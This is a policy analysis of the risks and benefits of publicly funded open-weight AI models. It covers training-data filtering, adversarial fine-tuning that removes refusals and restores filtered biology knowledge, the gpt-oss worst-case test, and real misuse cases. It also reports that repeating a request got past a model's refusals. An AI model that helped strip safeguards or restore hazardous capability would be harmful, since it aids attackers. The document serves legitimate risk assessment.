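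Multilingual training data poses a further problem for European models, which neither study tested. Both teams trained on mainly English text, whereas EUROPA has to cover 24 languages. An English word list will not catch a virology paper in Polish, and a classifier trained on English examples may miss it too. Because a model can learn a fact in one language and use it in another, dangerous knowledge that gets past the filter in one language could become available in the others. O'Brien and colleagues list the many languages of web text among the reasons it is hard to curate.

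The most discouraging result comes from models trained on biological sequences instead of text. Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data that excluded viral proteins. Without this filter, models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations as their size increased. The filtered models achieved 99% of that improvement for non-viral proteins but only about 36% for viral ones, an uncertain estimate with an interval of 13% to 60%.

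The team then trained the models on the missing sequences, which restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, about 0.4% of the compute used in its original training, and cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

The main difference from text is that most of the relevant protein sequences are already in public databases, so an attacker would not have to pay experts to collect them. The study is limited because the team trained each model only once and measured predictions about viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. It still matters to research funders because a model that handles only proteins probably falls outside the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the conditions of a grant may be the only binding rules on its release.

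The models in these experiments are all much smaller than EUROPA. If EUROPA has 50 billion active parameters, processing 305 million tokens, as in the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models, would take about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, or 64 GPU-hours at the speed assumed for JUPITER. If it needed a hundred times as much text, the attack would take 6,400 GPU-hours, whereas training EUROPA on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3 million. Even at the higher estimate, restoring the knowledge would cost far less than training the model, unless the necessary text were hard to get.

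Another method, which may suit public projects better, is to confine the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that developers can cut that part out before publishing the weights. They can then offer the complete model to trusted users only. Roland and colleagues (2026), cited by Maiwald and colleagues, trained language models of up to 5 billion parameters this way and found a stronger effect in larger ones. Durable protection remains a research goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists filters that developers could share, methods for removing knowledge from open models, and tests of whether the knowledge can easily be trained back in.

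### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its staff tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a version that no longer refused requests and trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They assumed a skilled attacker who had a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They did not test self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from a dangerous level.

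The researchers tested whether the altered gpt-oss model would reach "High" capability in OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High. To estimate marginal risk, they also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

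In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the DeepSeek model. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but on most tests another open model already scored close to the unaltered gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, it never beat o3, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

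The comparison with other open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the team did not give those models the same hostile training. The comparison with the High level could understate the danger of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more data, better tools, or restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have produced a more dangerous version.

The study also casts doubt on weaker forms of filtering. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an existing filter for weapons-related text and roughly halved the data from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Halving the data on a subject is much milder than removing it, and the two models may differ in other ways. Still, a developer can truthfully say that it filtered its training data even when the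 model has lost almost none of its ability in the filtered subject.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while METR's table shows eight adopted and one more partly addressed.

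OpenAI partly addressed the item that matters most to anyone who wants to copy the procedure, METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share or explain them. Outsiders can therefore check many of the scores, but not whether the thresholds were sensible or how close the model came to them.

METR also notes that the assumed attacker does not cover the case where a biology company retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the result, which others could then build on. OpenAI had ruled this case out of scope, but it is the expected use of a European model that funders want companies to adapt.

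A university consortium would find the experiment hard to repeat. OpenAI used its most effective training methods, its own biology data and a stronger closed model for comparison. A consortium could not match these, and a weaker attack makes a model look safer than it is. The consortium could honestly report that it had failed to make its model dangerous, and a better-equipped attacker could still succeed a month after release. Outside specialists could help, but they would need access to the weights, substantial computing time and probably more than three weeks.

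### A laboratory trial with novices

Even a well-run benchmark test doesn't measure how much a model helps someone do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial on this question. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone.

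The main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result most favourable to the models was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with the models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, even when they did not finish.

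Because so few people finished, the team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. The model estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to more than a doubling, so the trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates it observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

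The trial used closed models, but it is relevant to open weights because the companies had switched off their safety classifiers, the programs that screen questions and answers. This made the participants' conditions closer to those of someone running a downloaded copy. However, the participants could not retrain the models and had only four hours of instruction in using them. A skilled person who prepared a model for a novice might get more out of it.

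The models did much better on benchmarks than in practice. Some had outperformed experts on written tests, yet both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences, and the novices could not always tell. A high score in a pre-release evaluation is therefore weak evidence that a model would enable an amateur to do harm, though a low score after a serious attack is better evidence that it would not, at least with the tools available at the time.

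Those tools have changed since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the main weaknesses of the models in the trial. People are also gaining practice with language models, and software can connect the models to automated laboratory equipment. The team warns against treating its result as a worst-case estimate. The companies that supplied the trial's models have since released stronger ones, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

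The gpt-oss result also applies only to its time. It compared one model with the open and closed models of August 2025, so a developer releasing a stronger model cannot rely on its conclusion. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach the High capability level if progress continued at a similar pace. They also warned against considering only marginal risk, because a series of releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

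Published weights stay fixed while search tools and laboratory software improve. A pre-release evaluation can therefore provide, at best, evidence that a model adds little to what is already available, plus some margin for later improvements. That may well be enough for a model that trails the leading open ones. But if a model aims to lead, as EUROPA does, there may be no suitable open model to compare it with, and evaluators would have to judge its absolute risk.

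### Publishing the data without undoing the filter

Mandates that cover training data as well as weights have the advantage of letting outsiders check whether a filter worked. They can search the published text for hazardous documents, or train a small model on it and see what it learns. With the weights alone, they can test what the model answers, but it is harder to tell whether knowledge is missing or merely suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering their data without saying precisely what they removed, how much, or whether it helped. The gpt-oss result is a good reason to want those details.

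Publishing too much detail about a filter can defeat its purpose. The rejected documents contain the text an attacker would need to restore the knowledge that filtering removed. Most of that text may already be public, but it is scattered among hundreds of millions of other documents, and finding it takes most of the work. The *Deep Ignorance* team released its models and filtering code but withheld the rejected documents as a precaution. Rejected documents become more sensitive as filters become more accurate, because a crude filter that discards 8% of all documents rejects mostly harmless biology, while a precise filter rejects a small set of mostly dangerous documents.

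A consortium can avoid most of this tension by publishing all of its model's training data and nothing else. The FINETUNE call's request for training datasets does not cover documents that the filter rejected, because they were never part of one. Under the general Horizon terms, a team could deposit the rejected set in a repository and keep it closed, citing its legitimate interests.

Copyright makes this solution harder to use. If a team that cannot legally republish its corpus releases its list of sources and filtering code instead, anyone who rebuilds the dataset can also see which documents the safety filter removes. The team could leave that filter out of the public code, but then nobody could reproduce the dataset exactly.

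It could still publish the share of text removed from each broad subject and language, and confidentially give the word lists and rejected documents to the AI Office or an outside evaluator. The public would have to trust the evaluator, so this is less than full openness, but it offers more than the developer's own assurance. OpenEuroLLM has not had to choose yet, because it did not filter Prelude for safety. If it adds a filter for its final models and reuses the same sources, a comparison with Prelude's published data could reveal what the filter removed.

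For biological models, some researchers would rather restrict the hazardous data itself. Maiwald and colleagues cite a proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern* (2026), and their own results give it some support. When they removed only certain groups of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those groups and performed about as well on others. Controlling data on a few dangerous families might therefore do little harm to the rest of biology, and would deprive an attacker of the data needed to undo the filtering.

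Such controls come too late for sequences already in public databases, since people have copied those as freely as they copy model weights. They could work for new data, such as measurements of how particular mutations change a virus. But Horizon makes open data the default, so the biologists who produce the measurements would have to justify keeping them closed, possibly years before anyone trains a model on them.

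## What observation of released models shows about benefits and added risk

An attacker who can easily download a stronger open-weight model has little reason to use a weaker European one. A consortium could therefore find a worrying capability in its own tests and still reasonably argue that publishing the weights would add almost no risk.

### The marginal-risk comparison

Marginal risk is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it. An evaluator has to estimate it separately for each kind of harm, since a model can be far behind its rivals in programming and ahead of them in virology. If attackers can strip the safeguards from the European model, they can strip them from its rivals too, so the right baseline is the best rival after hostile retraining. OpenAI did not retrain the other open models this way when it compared gpt-oss with them.

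Timing matters as much as the size of the gap. Suppose a funded model makes some dangerous capability public T months before another open model would have done so, and public access to that capability causes expected harm h per month. The release then adds roughly

added harm ≈ h × T.

T is zero if another open model already has the capability, and has no obvious end if nobody else would ever have released such a model. The formula is crude, because h would probably fall as defenders adapt. But it shows why the gap between open and closed models matters to a funder: if a funded model matched the best closed models on the day of its release, T would be about the time other open models take to catch up.

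### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that this lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

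That rule favors open models. When the researchers required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The gap averaged 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Leading closed developers do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise only because outside hosting companies sometimes run open models badly.

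In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it is based on private tests or hidden answers. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one. The company changed several of the tests at the same time, so the switch to private questions may explain only part of the difference.

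The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) directly measured the hacking ability of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

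The institute also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when new. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months.

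AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. The networks had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI did not tune the open models for their best performance and may have slightly underestimated them. It also warns against extrapolating, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps it had recorded in April 2026. A four-month lag before such a jump does not show that open models will repeat it four months later.

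Later cyber results fall towards the upper end of that range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. In tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

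For general ability, the latest estimate of the lag is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with a given score to the release of the weights of each open model that matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because no better open model had come out in those 29 days. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

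The lag is between two and seven months, depending on the skill, the test and the date. Improvement over a few months can be minor or a jump like the one in April. None of these studies measures harm.

### Where the European models stand

When Artificial Analysis published its new index, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and the best models whose weights were already public scored 32. Closed models have extended their lead since then, because Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

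Switzerland's Apertus is hard to place on this scale. Artificial Analysis' *Apertus 70B Instructの知能、性能、料金の分析* has no current score for it, because no company offers the model through a public interface. CloudPrice's *Apertus 70B Instruct*, on a price-comparison site, lists an older result of 7.7 and a rank of 223. The score comes from a different version of the index and cannot be set beside 32 or 46, but the rank leaves little doubt. The site also gives Apertus about 30% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions on which random guessing scores 25%. OpenAI reported about 80% for gpt-oss-120b. (Apertus 1.5, the newer version, has a reasoning mode and should do better.)

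EuroLLM-22B appears to perform at a similar level to Apertus. Its developers reported that it scored 69.8% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and that Apertus scored 67.9%. Prelude 9B is smaller than either model.

Lack of compute does not fully explain these results. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, both less than the 6.3 × 10^24 calculated for Apertus. Better data, more training after the main run and accumulated skill presumably account for much of the difference. Epoch AI also estimates 9.7 × 10^24 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, just under the AI Act's threshold, so the Act might not presume systemic risk for this model, even though AISI chose it as one of two likely leaders in open-weight hacking ability.

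EUROPA's prize provides very roughly 10^25 FLOP. If Domyn uses this computing time as efficiently as DeepSeek did, it has about enough to match a leading open model from the spring of 2026 without crossing the compute threshold.

### Whether a model behind the open frontier adds risk

The argument that the European models released so far add almost no risk is mostly right. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. They did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Taking European models such as Apertus or Prelude off the internet would not stop anyone from repeating this with GLM-5.3.

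The argument is weaker where a European model is better than its overall score suggests. EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM train their models for languages that Chinese and American developers have less reason to prioritize. If one of these models writes more natural Latvian or Maltese than Kimi does, it could help with fraud or political manipulation in those languages, and an index built on programming and science tasks would not measure this ability. The added risk is probably small, since fraud does not require perfect prose, but it would come from the language ability that the funder paid for. Size can also matter, because a weaker model that runs on a laptop is available to people who could never run a trillion-parameter model themselves.

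EUROPA is a different case because its funder asked for a model that outperforms the state of the art. It should be compared with the best open models available on the day it is released, not today's. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). If open models stay three to seven months behind, they will match it between February and June 2027. If EUROPA were as good as Fable 5.2 and came out in mid-2027, it would then arrive at about the same time as equally capable open models, or after them.

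To add much risk, Domyn would have to match closed models from around the beginning of 2027 or later. AISI describes the lag before similar abilities become available without safeguards as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed systems. If Domyn did keep pace with those systems until release day, it would give everyone their abilities months early, and defenders would lose that preparation time.

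All of this assumes that other developers keep publishing weights. Some have become more selective. Meta built its reputation in this field on the open Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an online interface. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus the same way, and TecAdmin reports that the company's Qwen4-Max, from November, is also closed.

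For now, plenty of others are taking their place. Moonshot and the French company Mistral both released the weights of large models in early November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, and Amazon followed on 1 December. If new releases stopped, the baseline would stop rising but would not fall, because copies of the old models would remain. Apertus would still be behind it. However, a later and stronger European model could be ahead of all other released models, and its T could then be years.

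Small additions can also accumulate. Wallace and colleagues raised this worry about gpt-oss, and Epoch AI's scores illustrate it:

| Open-weight model | Release | Capability score | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
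| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 3.4 |

Each of the four releases raised the score by less than half of the 8-point gap between open and closed models, and each gain was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Each developer could have compared its model with the best one already available and concluded that its own release added little. Together, however, the four releases added 9.4 points in eleven months. This can happen because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A funder that supports a series of models would do better to compare each one with the best model available at a fixed earlier date as well as with the latest rival.

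### Documented misuse of open-weight models

Few public cases identify both the model and the culprit. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team found malware in emails to government offices. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands and then ran them on the victim's computer. The team attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to a group linked to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used a copy of the model hosted on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, rather than running it themselves, so someone could in principle have cut off their access.

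A month later, the security company ESET announced what it believed was the first AI-powered ransomware. The ransomware used the smaller gpt-oss model, which OpenAI had released three weeks before, to write its attack scripts. The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. The mistake shows how little investigators can infer from a program and the name of its model about who was involved and what they intended.

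The clearest evidence of scale concerns image models. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum for child sexual abuse material. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The charity warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and make the images offline, where nobody could detect them. This harm depends little on frontier capability or on training compute above 10^25 FLOP. It could become relevant to European funders if they begin to pay for open image models.

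On the public record, closed models have been no safer. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on AI and hacking, describes a spying campaign in late 2025 in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude to automate 80–90% of their operations. Anthropic itself disclosed the campaign, which it could do because the attackers' requests passed through its servers.

No developer has such records for downloaded copies, so the number of known cases doesn't show whether people misuse open models more than closed ones. A short list of cases for open models could mean that misuse is rare, or that it is common but goes unnoticed. The safeguards in open models do little to deter misuse. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times, and Kimi K3 helped with offensive hacking without refusing, according to The Decoder.

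### What open release has delivered

A model's benefits, like its risks, should be measured against what people can already download. If a weak European model adds little risk because people can download Kimi instead, it also adds little benefit for anyone who just wants a capable model. Its value has to come from something Kimi lacks, such as documented training data, better coverage of small languages or a European supplier.

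Businesses mostly choose models for their capability. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysts' newsletter, claims that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 model for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. The payments company Ramp and the accounting firm EY are adapting Nvidia's open models to financial documents, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

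Lower price is one benefit that has been measured. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. That saving would help criminals as well as legitimate users such as hospitals.

For publicly funded models, the evidence consists mainly of individual cases. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from one of the universities that built the Swiss model, names three:

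- The Canton of Ticino runs an in-house translation service on Apertus, so that sensitive government documents need not go to a commercial provider.
- Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model locally to prepare political news for its daily newsletter.
- Researchers used Apertus as one of the foundations for MeditronFO, a framework for building open medical models.

These users already exist, whereas a funder announcing a model that hasn't been built can only predict who will use it. But the account of them comes from the developer. Finding out whether Ticino's translations are better or cheaper than those of a commercial service would require comparing the two. Download counts also reveal little about benefits, because one download can serve a whole canton or never be used. The model page of Swiss AI, the initiative behind Apertus, showed about 8,180 downloads for the 70-billion-parameter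 version of Apertus 1.5.

Most of this reuse required only the weights, as did Portugal's Amalia and the model from the Commission's translators. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, examined 16 notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none provided the information on training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Companies use many of these models without that information.

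| Benefit | Least that the developer has to provide |
|---|---|
| Testing what a model can do | Remote access, without a ban on such tests |
| Adapting a model to a task or language | A remote training service, or the weights |
| Processing confidential documents in-house | The weights |
| Keeping the same version for years | The weights |
| Testing whether safeguards survive retraining | The weights, or supervised access to them |
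| Checking which texts a model learned from | The training data, or a secure way to search it |
| Repeating the training | The data, code and training settings |

Downloaded weights let researchers repeat an experiment on the same version of a model for as long as they have suitable hardware. Anthropic has promised not to retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, TecAdmin reports, but after that date researchers may be unable to repeat experiments that used it.

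AIAL, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, grades the summaries of training content that providers publish under the AI Act. It gave the first version of Apertus 92.90% for transparency, the best result up to then. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* reports a score of only 54.24% for the next version. The new summary states that the developers used web crawlers, for example, but does not explain how. Closed models need such a summary too, so the grading does not depend on openness, but fully open data makes it possible to check whether a summary is true.

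Coverage of small languages depends less on openness than funders tend to suggest. Mozilla cites a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. The broadcaster's success supports paying for small languages and keeping control local, but it hardly supports a rule that all training data must be public. In Europe, open weights do help, because a team that speaks the language can improve the model after the original grant ends.

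The case for independence from foreign suppliers is strongest where an organisation needs a model that no outsider can change or switch off. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

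GLM-5.2 is Chinese, so Hugging Face still depended on a foreign developer's willingness to publish, though not on any provider's servers. A European model could remove the dependence on foreign developers, which is much of what the Commission hopes EUROPA will do. Mistral's new model already gives European users some of this independence, as does Apertus, which has documented data but is much less capable. EUROPA would have to improve on both to justify that hope, but the more capable Domyn makes it, the less Domyn can argue that release is safe because the model is behind the open frontier.

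## How funders in other sciences have restricted publication

If EUROPA were ahead of every open model, its public backers might want to withhold a model they had funded on the condition that it be open. Biology funders have already faced this problem. In 2011 the US government asked two scientific journals to leave the methods out of influenza papers it had funded. It dropped the request within months, partly because it had no way to share the missing details with the scientists who needed them. Human genetics has for years had a system for sharing restricted data with the scientists who need it.

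### The H5N1 papers of 2011–12

The bird flu virus H5N1 rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them, but by February 2013 it had killed 364 of the 615 people with confirmed infections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded two teams to find out what would make the virus spread more easily, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both produced modified viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human influenza.

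NIH did not recognise that the results could be misused until the teams had submitted their papers. Robert Webster, who sat on an expert panel that had looked at such work, recalled that the panel focused on laboratory safety and that worries about misuse "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

The work became public in September 2011, when Fouchier presented his findings at a conference in Malta. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review both manuscripts. The board unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments, advice it had never given before. The health department passed this advice on to the researchers and the journals, *Science* and *Nature*, but could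 not compel them to follow it. It also began looking for a secure way to give the full text to people with a legitimate need. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) records that the editors would consider shortened papers only if such a channel existed.

In January 2012, leading influenza researchers suspended this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the pause eventually lasted a year. In February, the World Health Organization (WHO) called 22 people to a meeting in Geneva. The WHO's account of the meeting appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The participants could not settle who would qualify for the full text, which organisation would decide, or how to keep the details confidential once laboratories around the world had them. They also doubted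 that cuts would achieve much, because the methods were not new and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. They concluded that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers.

Secrecy also carried a diplomatic risk. Under a 2011 agreement, countries provide influenza samples and receive some of the benefits of the research. The Congressional Research Service explains that they might stop sending samples if the United States withheld the findings from them.

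The NSABB met again at the end of March, when the government still had no channel to offer. This time the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and voted 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further changes. The journals then published both papers. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone do harm soon, because the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and airborne. The six dissenters found the same Fouchier manuscript "immediately and directly enabling". Members had also heard a classified briefing, so outsiders cannot tell how much the missing channel contributed to the reversal.

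Withholding weights should work better than withholding a laboratory method. An expert can fill a gap in a procedure, but cannot reconstruct a model's billions of weights from a paper about it and would have to train a new model instead. Developers can also keep a model on their own servers and admit only approved users, whereas the US government had no such channel for restricted access. This does not help researchers who need a copy of the weights, and giving them copies raises the same questions about eligibility and confidentiality that the WHO raised.

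In another respect, published weights are more dangerous than the H5N1 papers. A reader of the papers still needed a laboratory and considerable skill. Someone who asks a language model for help with a virus needs both too, but a model that can break into computers does much of the skilled work itself.

The board later drew up four questions for deciding whether to restrict influenza results: whether the result could cause substantial harm, whether it could do so soon, whether countermeasures are lacking, and whether someone could misuse it with little extra information and readily available skills. A funder could ask the same questions about a model. The one about countermeasures is especially useful, because the board suggested that a delay might be appropriate until countermeasures were ready, and defenders also need time to prepare for a new hacking model. But the board conceded that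 such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments", and its own 12–6 vote is good evidence that they do.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier's own government, in the Netherlands, treated sending his manuscript to an American journal as an export of sensitive technology. According to slides published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the government saw an export licence as the only instrument it had.

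According to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* (2012), Fouchier first planned to submit the paper without a licence. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 for submitting the paper without a licence, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

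Erasmus challenged the licence requirement in court and lost in September 2013. In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling because it found that the lower court should not have taken the case once the government had granted a licence. The appeal court therefore did not decide whether a European state may require a licence for a scientific paper.

The Dutch export rule is the closest legal precedent for a European consortium, because the state had the power to stop publication and could back it with criminal penalties. A funder can usually do little more than reduce or end a grant. To use export rules against the release of a model, a government would have to show that they cover its weights and act before the weights are uploaded, because uploading sends them to every country at once. The Dutch rule covered applied research but not fundamental research. That distinction is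 hard to draw for a virus experiment, and at least as hard for a model that universities train and companies are meant to use.

### US rules on funding dangerous research

After the H5N1 dispute, the US government moved its checks to an earlier stage. A March 2012 policy required federal agencies to review current and proposed projects that involved certain pathogens and types of experiment. The agency would then agree on precautions with the researchers and could write them into the grant. If precautions were not enough, it could ask for voluntary cuts to a paper, classify the research or end the funding.

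NIH found 785 projects that used the listed pathogens and designated only ten of them as research of concern, seven of which involved influenza. The review therefore restricted little research, but a list of pathogens can miss unexpected dangers. In 2001, scientists working on pest control accidentally made a mousepox virus that overcame vaccination in mice. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the new rules would have identified that experiment as a concern. Developers of general-purpose models routinely face the same problem, since nobody can predict a model's dangerous abilities from a grant proposal.

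The same analysts warn that under US export law, a project loses its exemption as "fundamental research" if the government requires a security review before publication. Foreign team members may then need licences to take part, and some universities refuse such funding. A release condition in a European grant could also deter good applicants, though it would not have exactly the same legal effect.

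The government planned to replace its older rules with a broader policy on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the broader policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for ending federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy.

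The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally appeared in July. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to enhance a pathogen in any of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed such work, concludes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's can no longer get federal money.

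For borderline proposals, researchers and their institution must write a risk assessment and a plan for avoiding the banned outcomes. A single independent body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Researchers must also declare in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist or institution that violates the policy can lose its current grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

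Much of this is not yet in place. The agencies had until mid-October 2026 to set up the review body but do not appear to have announced it. Their own detailed rules are due in January 2027. In September 2026, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) was still urging agencies to adopt defined criteria for what counts as dangerous.

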